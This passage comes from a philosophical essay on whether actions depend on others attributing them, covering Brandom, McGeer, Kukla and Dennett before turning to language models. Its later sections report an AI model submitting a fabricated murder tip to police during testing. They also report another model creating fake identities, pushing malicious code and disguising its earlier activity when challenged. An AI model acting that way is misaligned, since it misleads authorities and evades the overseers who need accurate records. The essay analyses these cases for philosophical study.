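One could say the same about action. Perhaps people have the concept of an action because they needed to know whom to thank and whom to blame. But to justify saying that Vera acted on a particular occasion, they would point to facts about her. That would stop the regress, because no particular action would need an attributor, but it would also give up the claim that attribution makes a motion an action. De Mesel compares responsibility with circles, which are plane figures because of a rule for using the word "circle".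 The rule settles what we call a circle, but ripples on a pond were circular before anyone had the word, and people may have raised their arms before anyone had the concept of an action. De Mesel might object that reality has no structure apart from our concepts, but that doctrine is controversial.

### Blame as a kind of training

McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, agrees that being responsible depends on a capacity, but thinks that holding people responsible helps to build it. She begins with two common readings of Strawson. On the first, responsible agents are like fashionable clothes. A man can be wrong about whether his white knee-socks are fashionable, but the people who set the fashion can't all be wrong. On the second, responsible agents are like red things. We pick out red things by how they look to us, but their colour is a property they have however they look, and everyone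 could be wrong about an object that gives off a distorting haze.

McGeer objects to the comparison with fashion because some societies have put animals on trial. If a society's norms determined who is responsible, those animals really were responsible for their crimes. She has more sympathy for the comparison with colour, on which our reactions pick out people who can recognise and respond to moral reasons. But suppose a woman has this capacity and fails to use it. If a chance glitch explains the failure, it seems unfair to blame her. If laziness explains it, we can ask whether she was able to overcome her laziness, and the same problem arises for that ability.

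McGeer's solution is to treat the capacity to respond to moral reasons as a skill. Unlike the fragility of a glass, a skill such as speaking a language has to be learned and kept up through practice. McGeer thinks other people's reactions provide the feedback this practice needs. Suppose a man resents a friend for repeating something he told her in confidence. He wants her to see what was wrong with it. If she apologises and he forgives her, she may be quicker to notice such things in future. If she tells him she thinks he is being unreasonable, he may be the one who learns something.

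McGeer calls these attitudes *proleptic* because they help to bring about the capacity they presuppose. On her view, someone needs only to be open to this kind of influence to be a responsible agent. Björnsson cites her view in *Responsibility* when he notes that people may sometimes need help from those around them to meet others' expectations. McGeer therefore interprets "You could have done otherwise" as encouragement to do better. She also thinks wrongdoers deserve blame in the sense that they deserve the feedback, though victims may feel that they meant something else by "deserve".

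This suggests the best reply to the regress. Parents treat a small child as slightly more responsible than she is, and she gradually becomes as responsible as they took her to be. Their own parents did the same for them. If responsibility comes in degrees, we can trace it back to creatures who had less and less of it, without needing an endless series of full agents or a first one who appeared suddenly.

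But the reply works by giving up the first step of the argument. Holding the child responsible helps to produce and maintain a capacity, and what she then does with it is her own action, whether or not anyone attributes it to her. Other people's reactions are continuing causes of her agency. McGeer also accepts that being open to this influence depends on objective features of the person that a stone or a parrot lacks. And McGeer's subject is responsibility for *moral* failings, but a baby who reaches for a cup is already doing something, well before it makes sense to resent her for anything.

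### The agent's own knowledge

Even if the regress has a solution, another worry is that Brandom explains thinking only from a scorekeeper's position. In his theory, to undertake a commitment is to do something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute it. Simonelli attributes this worry to McDowell, Sebastian Rödl, James Conant and Irad Kimhi, who think we understand what judging is by judging and being aware of what we are doing. Rödl makes a similar objection about action. When Vera bids, she doesn't normally find out that she is bidding by keeping score on herself, just as Wittgenstein's man doesn't wait to see whether his arm will go up.

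McDowell's example concerns perception. He imagines a man who sorts chicks by sex and is nearly always right, but who can't see any difference between the males and the females. The man finds himself inclined to say "male" or "female", and he trusts the inclination because he knows his record. McDowell thinks this lacks something as a case of perceptual knowledge. Brandom replied that he saw no reason there couldn't be creatures whose whole contact with the world was like that.

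The corresponding agent would notice an arm going up, remember that this usually happens when she has committed herself to bidding, and conclude that she was probably bidding. She might be right every time, and other scorekeepers might find nothing wrong with her. But she would know about her bids the way the auctioneer does, and it is doubtful that they would be her actions in the ordinary sense.

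Simonelli's remedy is to add to the score what a person can do and what she can't help doing. Suppose she is looking at some coloured blocks in good light. She can make far more judgements about them than she does, for instance that one red block is slightly more orange than another. If a clearly red block is in front of her, she can't help judging that it is red. A scorekeeper who knew where she was looking would say that she was entitled to the first judgement and committed to the second. Simonelli thinks the two descriptions match because they describe the same activity, one from the point of view of the person engaged in it and the other from someone else's.

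Commitments and beliefs don't always match, and he considers this an advantage. Someone may say things during an argument that together imply a contradiction. She is then committed to the contradiction, but she can't knowingly believe it. Once her opponent points it out, she can't sincerely go on holding everything she said, which is how arguments change people's minds.

Mismatches are much more common in action than in perception. If Vera has decided to stop at five hundred pounds, she is committed to stopping but still able to go on. So a theory of action would have to rely more on Simonelli's additions than his theory of perception does.

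It is also unclear whether Vera's abilities and compulsions supply what the critics found missing. Saying that she can raise her arm, or can't help raising it, does not show that she knows she is raising it, since a sleepwalker also has abilities and compulsions. Simonelli describes his account as explaining the view from within, but from the outside. His critics may accept everything he says about Vera's abilities and still ask how she knows, without looking, that she is the one raising her arm.

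## Disagreement, error and refusal among attributors

However the regress ends, attributors will disagree, make mistakes, and refuse to treat some people as agents. What follows for a social-attribution account depends on how it links attribution to action. There are at least three ways to state the link:

- **One-attributor condition:** a motion is an action if and only if at least one attributor treats it as something the mover did.
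- **Community condition:** a motion is an action if and only if the mover's community treats it as something the mover did.
- **Correctness condition:** a motion is an action if and only if the norms of the practice make it correct to treat it as something the mover did.

Suppose a man is in hospital after a stroke, and his hand lifts as his daughter leaves. She thinks he waved, but the nurse, who has seen the hand jerk all week, thinks it jerked again.

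On the one-attributor condition, the old man's motion was an action because his daughter thinks it was, and the nurse is wrong no matter how many times she has seen his hand jerk. But the two women plainly disagree, which they wouldn't if the motion were an action *for the daughter* and not *for the nurse*. If the daughter learned that his hand also lifts every forty seconds when the room is empty, she would conclude that he hadn't waved, not that the motion had stopped being a wave for her.

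The community condition doesn't determine whether a motion is an action while opinion is divided. Fossen, in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, reports that Brandom calls a communal verdict a "fiction", because individuals, not communities, accept or reject things. Some communities have meetings or officials to settle questions for everyone, but a vote on the ward wouldn't settle whether the old man waved.

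Brandom rejects both conditions as accounts of what makes something correct, because the first makes each individual infallible and the second makes the community infallible. On Fossen's reading, he instead holds that every scorekeeper distinguishes what is correct from what people merely take to be correct. The daughter and the nurse share this distinction but apply it differently, and because there is no official score, they can only compare reasons. Habermas doubted that this gives us real objectivity, and Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, calls the doubt understandable. In the hospital, though, comparing reasons should work quite well, because both women know to watch the hand.

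### The castaway

A woman survives a shipwreck and lives for twenty years on an island where nobody finds her. She opens coconuts with a stone and cuts a notch in a tree each morning. Everyone at home believes she drowned, so under the community condition none of her movements on the island count as actions.

Under the one-attributor condition, she can be her own attributor, but she makes mistakes too. One night her arm jerks in her sleep and knocks over her water jar. She half remembers the movement and concludes that she lashed out at a mosquito. Since she is the only attributor and has attributed the motion to herself, it counts as her action under the condition.

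The correctness condition gives better results. By the norms she learned before the wreck, opening the coconuts was an action and the jerking movement wasn't, whether or not anyone was there to apply those norms.

But suppose she reached the island as a baby and survived. She has never belonged to any practice, but she tries out stones, throws away the ones that crumble, and keeps a good one under the tree. If the norms have to come from a practice she belongs to, she never acts. Brandom might accept this, as he does for the cat, but it is hard to believe about someone who saves a good stone for the next day. If the norms can be ours instead, we can correctly say that she opened the coconut. But then, as with De Mesel's genealogy of responsibility, the practice seems to explain how we came to have the concept without making any of her motions actions.

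### The witch

Suppose a fishing village loses its boats in a storm and blames a widow whom several people saw muttering on the harbour wall. She did mutter, so the dispute is about whether "raising a storm" is also a correct description of what she did. If we extend the one-attributor and community conditions to such descriptions, the villagers are right that she raised the storm.

Suppose instead that the widow had an epileptic fit on the wall, and the whole village took her convulsions for spell-casting. Both of the original conditions then imply that the fit was something she did.

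The implications of the correctness condition depend on the village's norms. The villagers presumably think they may punish a woman for a storm only if she really caused it, which is why they question witnesses. By that standard they are wrong about her, and another villager could say so without appealing to outside norms. This is the usual reply to the worry that a social account must endorse whatever a society does, and it is a good but limited one.

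However, another village might have the rule that whoever the three oldest men name has cast the spell. If the old men name the widow, a critic has no mistake to find. We could object that this rule only decides whom to punish, like the chief's law in Geach's story of the palm tree, and has nothing to do with action. That seems right, but the reason is that the rule takes no account of whether the widow *did* anything.

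Fossen discusses a ritual in which people attribute beliefs or intentions to bricks. He says that whether the bricks are participants is "in some sense a normative matter", which depends on whether treating them as participants is appropriate on some interpretation of the practice. He doesn't say that the bricks would be agents. But the obvious reason it isn't appropriate is that bricks can't do anything, whatever the ritual.

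### The queen's shilling

Pippin accuses Brandom of a kind of conventionalism, on which existing practices settle what people are really committed to. The charge is a little surprising, since Pippin himself denies that there is a fact of the matter about what it takes to be an agent, but Brandom's examples invite it. Brandom says that the Kwakiutl, a Native American people, can't all be wrong about which gestures are proper greetings among them, and that a community can't be wrong about who is married.

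Brandom also gives an admittedly simplified account of how the British army recruited in the eighteenth century. A man who accepted "the queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer had enlisted. Disguised officers offered the coin in taverns, as if out of kindness, to men who had drunk all their money. The men found out what accepting it meant when they sobered up. Pippin takes Brandom to be saying that such a man was truly committed to serve, which Pippin thinks most of us would deny.

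Fossen replies that people can always dispute whether something is a matter of mere convention. Greeting with the right hand is arbitrary only if none of the community's other commitments bear on the choice, and the controversy over gay marriage shows that people think their community can be wrong about who is married. He adds that every practice has more than one possible interpretation. Perhaps the drunk man and the officers all privately think that taking the coin unknowingly isn't enough to enlist, but keep up the pretence. Fossen calls a practice *farcical* if people behave as though it created genuine commitments when, in some scorekeeper's judgement, it doesn't.

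This shows that Brandom's theory allows for critics of the practice, but not that the critics are right, because another scorekeeper may accept the practice at face value. That may be tolerable for enlistment, since an army confers that status. But the man in the tavern took the coin whether or not he enlisted. If the officer had pushed it into the hand of someone who had passed out, the army might still have claimed him as a recruit, but he wouldn't have taken anything, however anyone interpreted the practice.

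### People whose standing others deny

Suppose a slave plans her escape for months and walks out one night, in a society that officially regards slaves as tools. If only the owners' opinions count as the community's, the community condition implies that her escape was not an action. The one-attributor condition implies that it was, since a friend can attribute the escape to her, but that condition also counts the widow's convulsions as an action.

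The owners' behaviour doesn't fit their doctrine. They lock the doors, punish her as an example to others, and question her about who helped her, which nobody would do with a runaway cart. On the correctness condition, we can say that by the norms they actually follow, she escaped. In a related argument against Pippin, Ingram claims that being accepted as a rational agent and a fellow speaker is a form of esteem, which domination restricts. The owners can deny her this esteem and refuse to answer to her for anything, while still relying on her being an agent whenever they threaten her.

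But if the owners were more consistent, and only ever fenced the slaves in and chased them as they would cattle, their norms would provide no grounds for criticising the owners, and she would still have escaped.

### Did the manager give an order?

Refusals to grant someone standing are often less complete than this. *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (2014), by the philosopher Quill Kukla, is about speakers whose words have less force than the speakers were entitled to give them, because of how others receive those words. Townsend describes Kukla's main example in detail in *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities*. Celia manages a factory floor where most of the workers are men. Her job authorises her to give orders, and she phrases them as any manager would. But because she is a woman, the workers take her to be making requests. They often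 don't comply and don't explain why, and when they do comply, they are annoyed that she isn't grateful.

An order from someone with authority creates an obligation, whereas a request leaves the other person free to refuse. Kukla thinks the workers turn Celia's orders into requests by how they receive them (their *uptake*). This follows from what Kukla calls materialism about normative statuses, the view that an obligation or permission exists only if it makes a practical difference to how people are disposed to behave. Kukla adds that nobody fully controls the force of their own words, but that losing control becomes an injustice when the loss systematically follows and worsens a social disadvantage.

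Barba (2022) compares Kukla's view with two others in *Deliberative Injustice*. Rae Langton holds that improper uptake prevents a speech act from being fully performed, which suggests that Celia tried to give an order and failed. Bianchi holds that Celia did give an order, but that a communication failure kept it from having the effect she intended.

The conditions for action have counterparts for orders, which also give different answers. If one attributor is enough, Celia's words were both an order, because her boss treats them as an order, and a request, because the workers treat them as a request. The workers were then both obliged to move the boxes and free to refuse. If the community decides, we need to know whether the community is the factory floor or the whole company. If the correct attribution decides, Celia gave an order, because her job entitled her to and she used the usual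 words.

The last answer seems best. If Celia really made a request, a worker who ignored it only declined a favour, and it is hard to explain what he did wrong. Kukla can say that the wrong lies in the uptake itself, which deprived her of an act she was entitled to perform. But that entitlement is also a normative status, so on Kukla's own view it must make some difference to how people behave, and the workers don't behave as if she had it. Presumably she has it because the company appointed her and would back her in a dispute. But if the company's dispositions can give her the authority to issue orders, they can presumably also make what she says an order, even when the men hear it as a request.

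But if the company never once supported Celia, after a year or two we might doubt that she had any authority, and it would then be more accurate to say that she "tried and failed to give an order". The workers need not all have misheard her, either. One who says "Who are you to give me orders?" has understood what she is doing. Caponetto points out that a speaker may have authority and yet be taken to lack it, and that this can silence her even when she has secured uptake.

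"Requested" is the least convincing of the three answers, because Celia never offered the workers a choice. Langton's best-known example is a clearer case, in which a woman says "No" to a man's sexual advances and he takes her to be playing coy. It is debatable whether she succeeded in refusing him, but his interpretation can't have turned her "No" into consent, because she didn't decide to consent.

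On all three answers, Celia *did something*. She told the men to move the boxes, and even a failed attempt to give an order is an action. Barba says that people in her position suffer damage to their status as agents, because others hamper their ability to pursue projects through speech. That harm is serious, but the person who suffers it is already an agent. Kukla's example therefore supports the view that other people help settle *which* act someone performs, but not the view that they settle *whether* she acts.

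The same goes for Townsend's real example, the sandstone monolith Uluru in central Australia. The Anangu, an Aboriginal community, have been its legally recognised owners since 1985, and their law forbids visitors to climb it. In a 2004 park guide, an elder told visitors, "You shouldn't climb it!" But until the climb closed in 2019, the government agency that ran the park jointly with the Anangu maintained the handrails and, in good weather, put up a sign saying "Climb Open". Tour companies presented climbing as a personal choice. Townsend argues that people treated a prohibition as a gentle request to respect the local culture. One visitor resented being *asked* not to climb, and so must have thought that someone had made a request.

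### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett's work suggests another way to defend a role for attributors. Perhaps we can recognize something as an action only from a certain point of view, even though it would be an action whether or not anyone took that view.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett discusses systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He calls this way of treating something the *intentional stance*. In *True Believers*, he contrasts two views of what these ascriptions describe. On the first, whether someone has a certain belief is like whether she has a certain virus, an internal fact that others can only make good guesses about. On the second, it is more like whether she has style or talent.

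Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, looks for a position between these. He considers a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. We can always transmit it by listing the dots one at a time, which takes 900 bits. If the dots are random, no shorter description will reproduce the picture exactly. But if each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with a few exceptions, we can state the rule and list the exceptions in far fewer bits. Dennett says a pattern is real if there is a description shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it." He also says patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", because a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognise.

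He extends this to beliefs and desires using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. These are the grid's only rules, but one can build a computer out of moving groups of cells, and the computer can play chess. Someone who didn't know this would have to work out the future of trillions of cells one tick at a time, while someone who did could usually predict what would happen next by working out White's best move, though she would sometimes be wrong.

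We take the same sort of shortcut when we predict what people will do. If we take Vera to be bidding, we can expect her arm to go up again when a rival raises the price and to stay down once she reaches her limit. If we take her to have a cramp, we expect none of this. The castaway's behaviour has such a pattern even if nobody ever sees it, and so does the slave's, which is why her owners lock the door. The widow's convulsions don't, because threats and bribes make no difference to them, and watching her wouldn't help anyone predict the next storm. Dennett says of astrology that nobody has ever got rich by betting on its patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others", and the same seems true of witch-finding.

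Dennett's view therefore gives good verdicts on all these cases without mentioning what anyone attributes. For Dennett, a possible observer is enough, but *How Beliefs are like Colors*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, makes belief depend more strongly on attributors. It holds that to have a belief is to live in a pattern that an *actual* attributor identifies with taking the world to be some way.

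Dennett does let the observer decide in one kind of case. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both interpretations predict her behaviour well over many years, and each man treats the other's occasional successes as noise. They may even disagree about whether she will decide to kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs, so the observer can choose between them. Some researchers in reinforcement learning similarly think that whether a system is an agent depends on the chosen frame of reference. Even so, Dennett concedes that in the last moments before Ella pulled a trigger, the evidence would shift sharply in Brown's favour. Brown and Jones could still disagree about her earlier beliefs, but they would have no comparable disagreement about whether she pulled the trigger.

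However, a motion's being predictable from what someone wants isn't quite enough to make it an action. Someone who knew what Davidson's climber wanted might well have predicted that his hands would open, though he didn't let go on purpose. The pattern that matters includes what he *would* have done if, say, his companion had shouted, "I've found a foothold", and describing that comes very close to describing the climber's control over his hands.

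### Whether attributors still matter

The correctness condition handles these cases better than the others do, but it is unclear how much it still depends on attributors. Treating the widow's fit as a spell was incorrect because she had no control over it, and treating the slave's escape as an action was correct because she planned it and carried out the plan. If the norms always require attributors to consider facts like these, an attribution is correct when it gets the mover's capacities right. The condition is then a capacity account, and "correctly attributed" adds no more to it than it did in Rosen's remark about the authentic Vermeer. If the norms require something else, such as agreement with the three oldest men, the condition does make action depend on attributors, but it gives the wrong answers.

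A defender can seek a position between these by comparing actions with adulthood. Whether someone is legally an adult depends on her age, which nobody confers on her, and on where the law sets the threshold. If the law raised the threshold from eighteen to twenty-one, a woman of nineteen would stop being legally an adult without changing in any other way. Perhaps our practice similarly sets how much control a person needs for a motion to be her action, while her capacities determine whether she has that much.

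This is plausible for borderline cases. When a passenger's foot presses the floor of the car at a red light, we might reasonably count that as something he did or as something that happened to him, and a community could settle the question either way. It could also be stricter or more lenient about what counts as action when people are half asleep. But it can't draw the line anywhere it likes. If a law made people adults at thirty, we would merely think the law strange, but if a community counted cramps as actions, we would think it had stopped talking about action.

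Brandom also thinks attributors matter because there can be no commitments without a practice of holding people to them. If he is right, the woman who grew up alone on the island never committed herself to anything, so there are many things she couldn't do, such as promise, bid or enlist, though she could still open a coconut.

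## Attributing actions to artificial systems

Language models raise nearly the opposite problem from the woman who grew up alone on the island, who acts without belonging to any practice. They are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their output fits easily into human practices, so people read it as answers, proofs, apologies and orders, but they dispute whether a language model *does* anything.

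A model has no body of its own, so its *outputs* take the place of bodily motions. An output may be text in a chat, a command that a web browser or other program carries out, or the movement of a robot the model controls. Like "motion", the word "output" leaves open whether anyone did anything. Ordinary verbs leave this open too, since we say that printers print and the wind closes doors.

An output, like a raised arm, can count as different things in different surroundings. The same line of text may delete a file in one program and only appear on the screen in another. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) say in *Transforming Agency* that tools such as these programs define the "bodies" of the systems that engineers build from language models.

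A model's outputs can also go wrong in something like the way a cramp does. Suppose a model instructs a browser to fill in a form without sending it, but a fault in the browser sends it anyway. In another case, the model's output includes the command to press "submit" because that was the next step in a task. Engineers reading the logs would care about this difference whether or not they called either event an action.

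### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page belonged to a site that collects tips about unsolved murders for the Philadelphia police. Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam, and it had gone no further.

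CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police said an Anthropic model had generated the tip. But they called on technology companies to prevent "their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement". They therefore attributed the submission to the system but assigned the company the duty to prevent it. Anthropic made a similar division when discussing the incidents in its report. It wrote that in most of the behaviours it reported, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and that the company was changing its training to make this less likely.

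Presumably nobody had made any of these attributions on the evening of 18 July. If an output is an action only when someone treats it as one, then the tip became an action only when somebody at Anthropic noticed it. That is as hard to believe as the parallel claim about the woman shading her eyes on the mountain path.

It is harder to say whether Claude *lied*. In Davidson's example, a man who spills his coffee while meaning to spill tea has acted, but he is wrong about what he is doing. Similarly, the output may have been directed at completing an example task and not at misleading detectives, as when someone testing a new booking site enters a made-up passenger. Suppose the page had made it obvious that real detectives would read the form. The innocent description looks right if Claude would then not have sent the tip, but the tip looks much more like a lie if Claude would have made the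 story more detailed and convincing.

What we say about Claude also affects what we say about Anthropic's staff. By the accordion effect, the staff who started the test unintentionally sent the police a false tip, just as a man who sets a sprinkler on a timer may unintentionally soak his neighbour's newspaper. But we usually stop extending the description when another agent's choice intervenes. For example, a woman who lends her brother a phone hasn't made the hoax call he makes with it. So the staff sent the tip if Claude is like the sprinkler, but only made it possible if Claude is like the brother. Neither comparison fits very well, since nobody at Anthropic picked the site or made up the story, but reprimanding the test run afterwards would be pointless.

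### Who signs a proof

The same questions arise when an AI system produces something welcome, such as a proof. A 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, lists only "OpenAI", the company behind ChatGPT, as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts that after a blogger named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the achievement belonged to the whole company. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a physics paper from February that handled authorship differently, listing Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, among its authors "on behalf of" ChatGPT.

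Anthropic credits proofs to Claude. The Leiden Declaration, a statement of values and recommendations for mathematicians to sign, reserves authorship for humans. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* quotes the Declaration's statement that credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems" and belong to humans within the mathematical community. Read strictly, this excludes OpenAI's signature as well as Claude's, because a company isn't human either.

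The mathematician Timothy Gowers objects to this passage. He thinks a future AI that reads the literature by itself and solves many of the problems it finds there should be eligible for authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* answers that the Declaration makes a political statement rather than deducing a conclusion from some universal concept of an author.

That seems right about authorship. A mathematical paper's author has usually found the argument, gets the credit for it, and has to answer for its mistakes. These normally went together, so nobody needed separate words for them. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* notes that most publishers now don't allow AI tools to be authors because they can't take responsibility, and that OpenAI itself has acknowledged concerns about who is accountable for the correctness of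 AI-assisted results. This is a good reason to withhold the title of author, and mathematicians may set conditions for their titles as universities do for professorships, but a model denied the title may still have found the proof.

The people who sign a paper don't get to decide who found its argument. If the records showed that an employee had supplied the decisive idea and the model had only filled in routine steps, crediting Claude would be a mistake whatever Anthropic's policy was. If they showed the reverse, leaving the model's name off wouldn't make the employee the discoverer. A comment on Silicon Reckoner compares giving credit to an AI with paying one's fare to the train. Nobody owes a train money, but it still gets people from New York to Philadelphia. The comparison may be fair about credit, but it doesn't settle whether finding a proof is more like what a train does or what a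 mathematician does.

### Only people keep score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that attributing agency to language models is a category mistake. He builds on Brandom's scorekeeping, the tracking of commitments and entitlements, and holds that when a person and a model exchange messages, only the person keeps score. People decide whether the output is correct and answer for what happens when someone relies on it, and the output counts as a move in the conversation only if a person takes it up. Fenoglio thinks this would remain true however capable the models became, and that better outputs would only make the mistake more tempting.

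On this view, an output that nobody reads has no communicative standing, and one that somebody reads and rejects counts only as a discarded move. If a filter marked the Philadelphia tip as spam, the tip had no standing until someone read it. But if a human crank's invented tip had landed in the same folder, it would have had just as little effect, and the crank would still have sent it. So uptake doesn't distinguish the crank from Claude. Fenoglio can say that the crank committed himself to a story and can therefore be accused of lying, whereas Claude made no commitment that could turn out to be false.

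Fenoglio describes tool-using systems as *delegated human agency*. People set the objectives, permissions and stopping conditions, and the software carries out the steps, sometimes by routes that nobody foresaw and faster than anyone can supervise. This account explains well why Anthropic has to answer for the tip, but it explains less about who sent it, because delegation doesn't rule out a second agent. When a manager delegates a letter to her assistant, the assistant writes it, even though the manager must answer for it.

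Fenoglio would reply that the assistant, unlike the model, occupies a position in which other people can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements. He insists that the requirement concerns position, not ability, so no test of a model's behaviour could show that the model meets it. Even a model that reported accurately on its own internal states wouldn't meet it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position, and denies only that a machine could acquire one on its own.

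It is hard for a social-attribution account to leave open whether artificial systems can occupy the social position of an agent while treating their abilities as irrelevant. Suppose a parliament made thermostats answerable for room temperature, with hearings and fines. If thermostats would then occupy that position, occupying it doesn't mean much. If they wouldn't, because a thermostat can't understand a challenge or change its answer, then ability matters, and we can ask which of the relevant abilities today's models have.

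Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, created several fake identities while pursuing its goal in a cybersecurity test and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A person who covers his tracks has to anticipate what others will hold against him, and the model's outputs at least varied with what others were likely to hold against it. Fenoglio can reply that predicting scorekeepers differs from being one, and that we can punish the person. That is true, but whether we can punish him afterwards doesn't determine what he did.

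The castaway, a woman who grew up alone, is a bigger difficulty. She has no position in any practice, so by Fenoglio's criterion she undertakes no commitments, yet opening the coconut is something she does. Fenoglio says he is talking about agency "in the normatively relevant sense", and in that sense he may well be right that current models don't promise, testify or lie. But his argument leaves open whether they perform simpler actions like the castaway's.

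### Letting treatment decide

On a social-relational view, a machine's status depends on how people relate to it, not on what goes on inside it. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have defended versions of this view, mainly in discussing whether robots deserve moral consideration. It starts from the fair observation that people don't inspect one another's brains before deciding whom to greet, thank or blame.

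Barandiaran and Almendros reject "social relationism" because it would make a machine's status depend on a convention that might have been different. They accept that a person talking to a chatbot has a genuine experience of conversation, although there is no agent at the other end. In their view, the user partly completes the exchange herself, as she might in an imaginary conversation with an absent friend, except that the replies come from outside her head.

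As an account of action, the social-relational view amounts to the community condition, and the proofs show what is wrong with it. Anthropic treats Claude as an author, and the signatories of the Leiden Declaration don't. We can accept that Claude is an author by one group's rules and not by the other's, but whether it found the proof can't depend on the group.

The people who treat an artificial system as an agent also have their own interests. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn of "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost between an institution and a machine whose moral status is disputed. They attribute these to design decisions rather than to AI as such. If how people treat a system determined who acted, a company could reduce its own part in a disaster by persuading the public to see its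 product as an independent agent. We would want to say that the company had misled people, but that requires a fact about who acted that doesn't depend on how people treat the product. A social-relational theorist can still say on moral grounds that people shouldn't treat the product as the culprit, but this is a weaker complaint than saying that it wasn't the culprit.

### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. They argue that a system has agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices an observer makes about how to look at it. They argue that each of four properties that agency supposedly requires depends on such a choice.

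An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Niels Bohr pointed out that a person's stick may count as part of her or as part of the world, depending on what she is doing with it. With a learning program, we can treat the agent as either the whole neural network and its random-number generator or only the network's last few layers. The best behaviour for the agent can depend on where we draw the boundary.

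An agent must also be the source of what it does. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is moved by the ball and its operator. Some researchers try to make this precise with causal models, which list variables and show how each affects the others. They then look for the pattern typical of an agent. But whether they find an agent in a given situation may depend on which variables they choose.

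Goals are harder still to attribute, because we can describe even a rock as aiming to roll downhill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock. We can likewise describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as aiming at 20°. The same problem arises mathematically when we try to discover a system's goal by asking which rewards its behaviour would maximise. If every output in every situation earns a reward of zero, all ways of behaving earn the same total, so whatever the system does is optimal. Behaviour alone can therefore never rule out the possibility that all the rewards are zero. To reach a more interesting answer, we have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

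Finally, an agent adapts to what it encounters. Whether a program that follows one fixed rule, always giving the same output for the same input, is adaptive depends on whether any change in output counts as adapting or only a change in the rule.

The table applies the four properties to the test run that produced the false tip.

| Property | A frame on which the run has it | A frame on which it doesn't |
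|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The model, its browser and the current task form one system | The model is only one part of a testing system that Anthropic runs |
| Source | The variables include which task the model came up with, and changing that changes the form | The variables include only the staff's instructions and what the browser sent |
| Goal | Completing an example task counts as a goal | Only a goal that nobody supplied counts |
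| Adaptation | Fitting the text to whatever page comes up counts | Only a lasting change in the model counts, and filling in a form makes none |

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, though they leave open how we should choose and mention usefulness as one possible test. Agency can be relative to a frame and still be a matter of fact, just as it is a fact that a passenger is at rest relative to her train and moving relative to the platform. Some frames are also much better than others. If we say a rock wants to convince us it is a rock, we can predict nothing more than we could from knowing it is a rock. But the claim that Claude was completing example tasks lets us predict that it would have filled in a booking form if the test had picked an airline's page, so by Dennett's standard it describes a real pattern.

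The argument about boundaries is weaker than it looks, because choosing between the model and the model with its browser only settles which system we are asking about. The result about goals concerns behaviour we observe without intervening, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn more by intervening. Testers could change the page, disable the submit button, or tell the model that detectives will read the form, and see what happens to the output.

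Describing people requires a frame as much as describing programs does. We could count Vera's catalogue as part of her, or describe her cramp as aiming to raise her arm, but nobody would conclude that the cramp was a bid relative to some frame. Still, the point about boundaries helps explain why people repeat the same arguments about Claude without settling them, since they often mean different things by the name.

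### A character that someone else wrote

"Claude" may refer to a trained model, to a single conversation or test run, or to the character that Anthropic tries to give all its models. This ambiguity is a particular problem for a practical-identity account, which requires something that can endorse a conception of itself.

A trained model by itself is a very large collection of numbers, and it does nothing until it is run. A single run does produce a connected series of outputs. The run on 18 July had one browser in which to fill in one form, which is close to Korsgaard's point that a person has only one body to act with. But that run ended long before October, so anyone who asked Claude then why it had sent the tip would have started another run, which could only try to reconstruct the reasons. The character lasts longer than a run, and Anthropic presumably means to credit it when naming Claude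 as an author. But the character appears in a great many runs at once, and Korsgaard wouldn't count simultaneous copies as one person.

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, argues that we hold people accountable on the assumption that someone persists over time as the owner of her commitments, and that companies undermine that assumption when they retrain a model, restore an earlier version, or run many copies in parallel. Rousse draws on Kant and Korsgaard to argue that reflective self-consciousness requires a unified standpoint from which someone makes up her own mind and changes it for reasons. An artificial system with such a standpoint would have to treat its assertions as lasting commitments and notice when new evidence conflicts with them. It would also have to be motivated to get things right as an end in itself, and to revise a commitment because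 it had turned out to be wrong.

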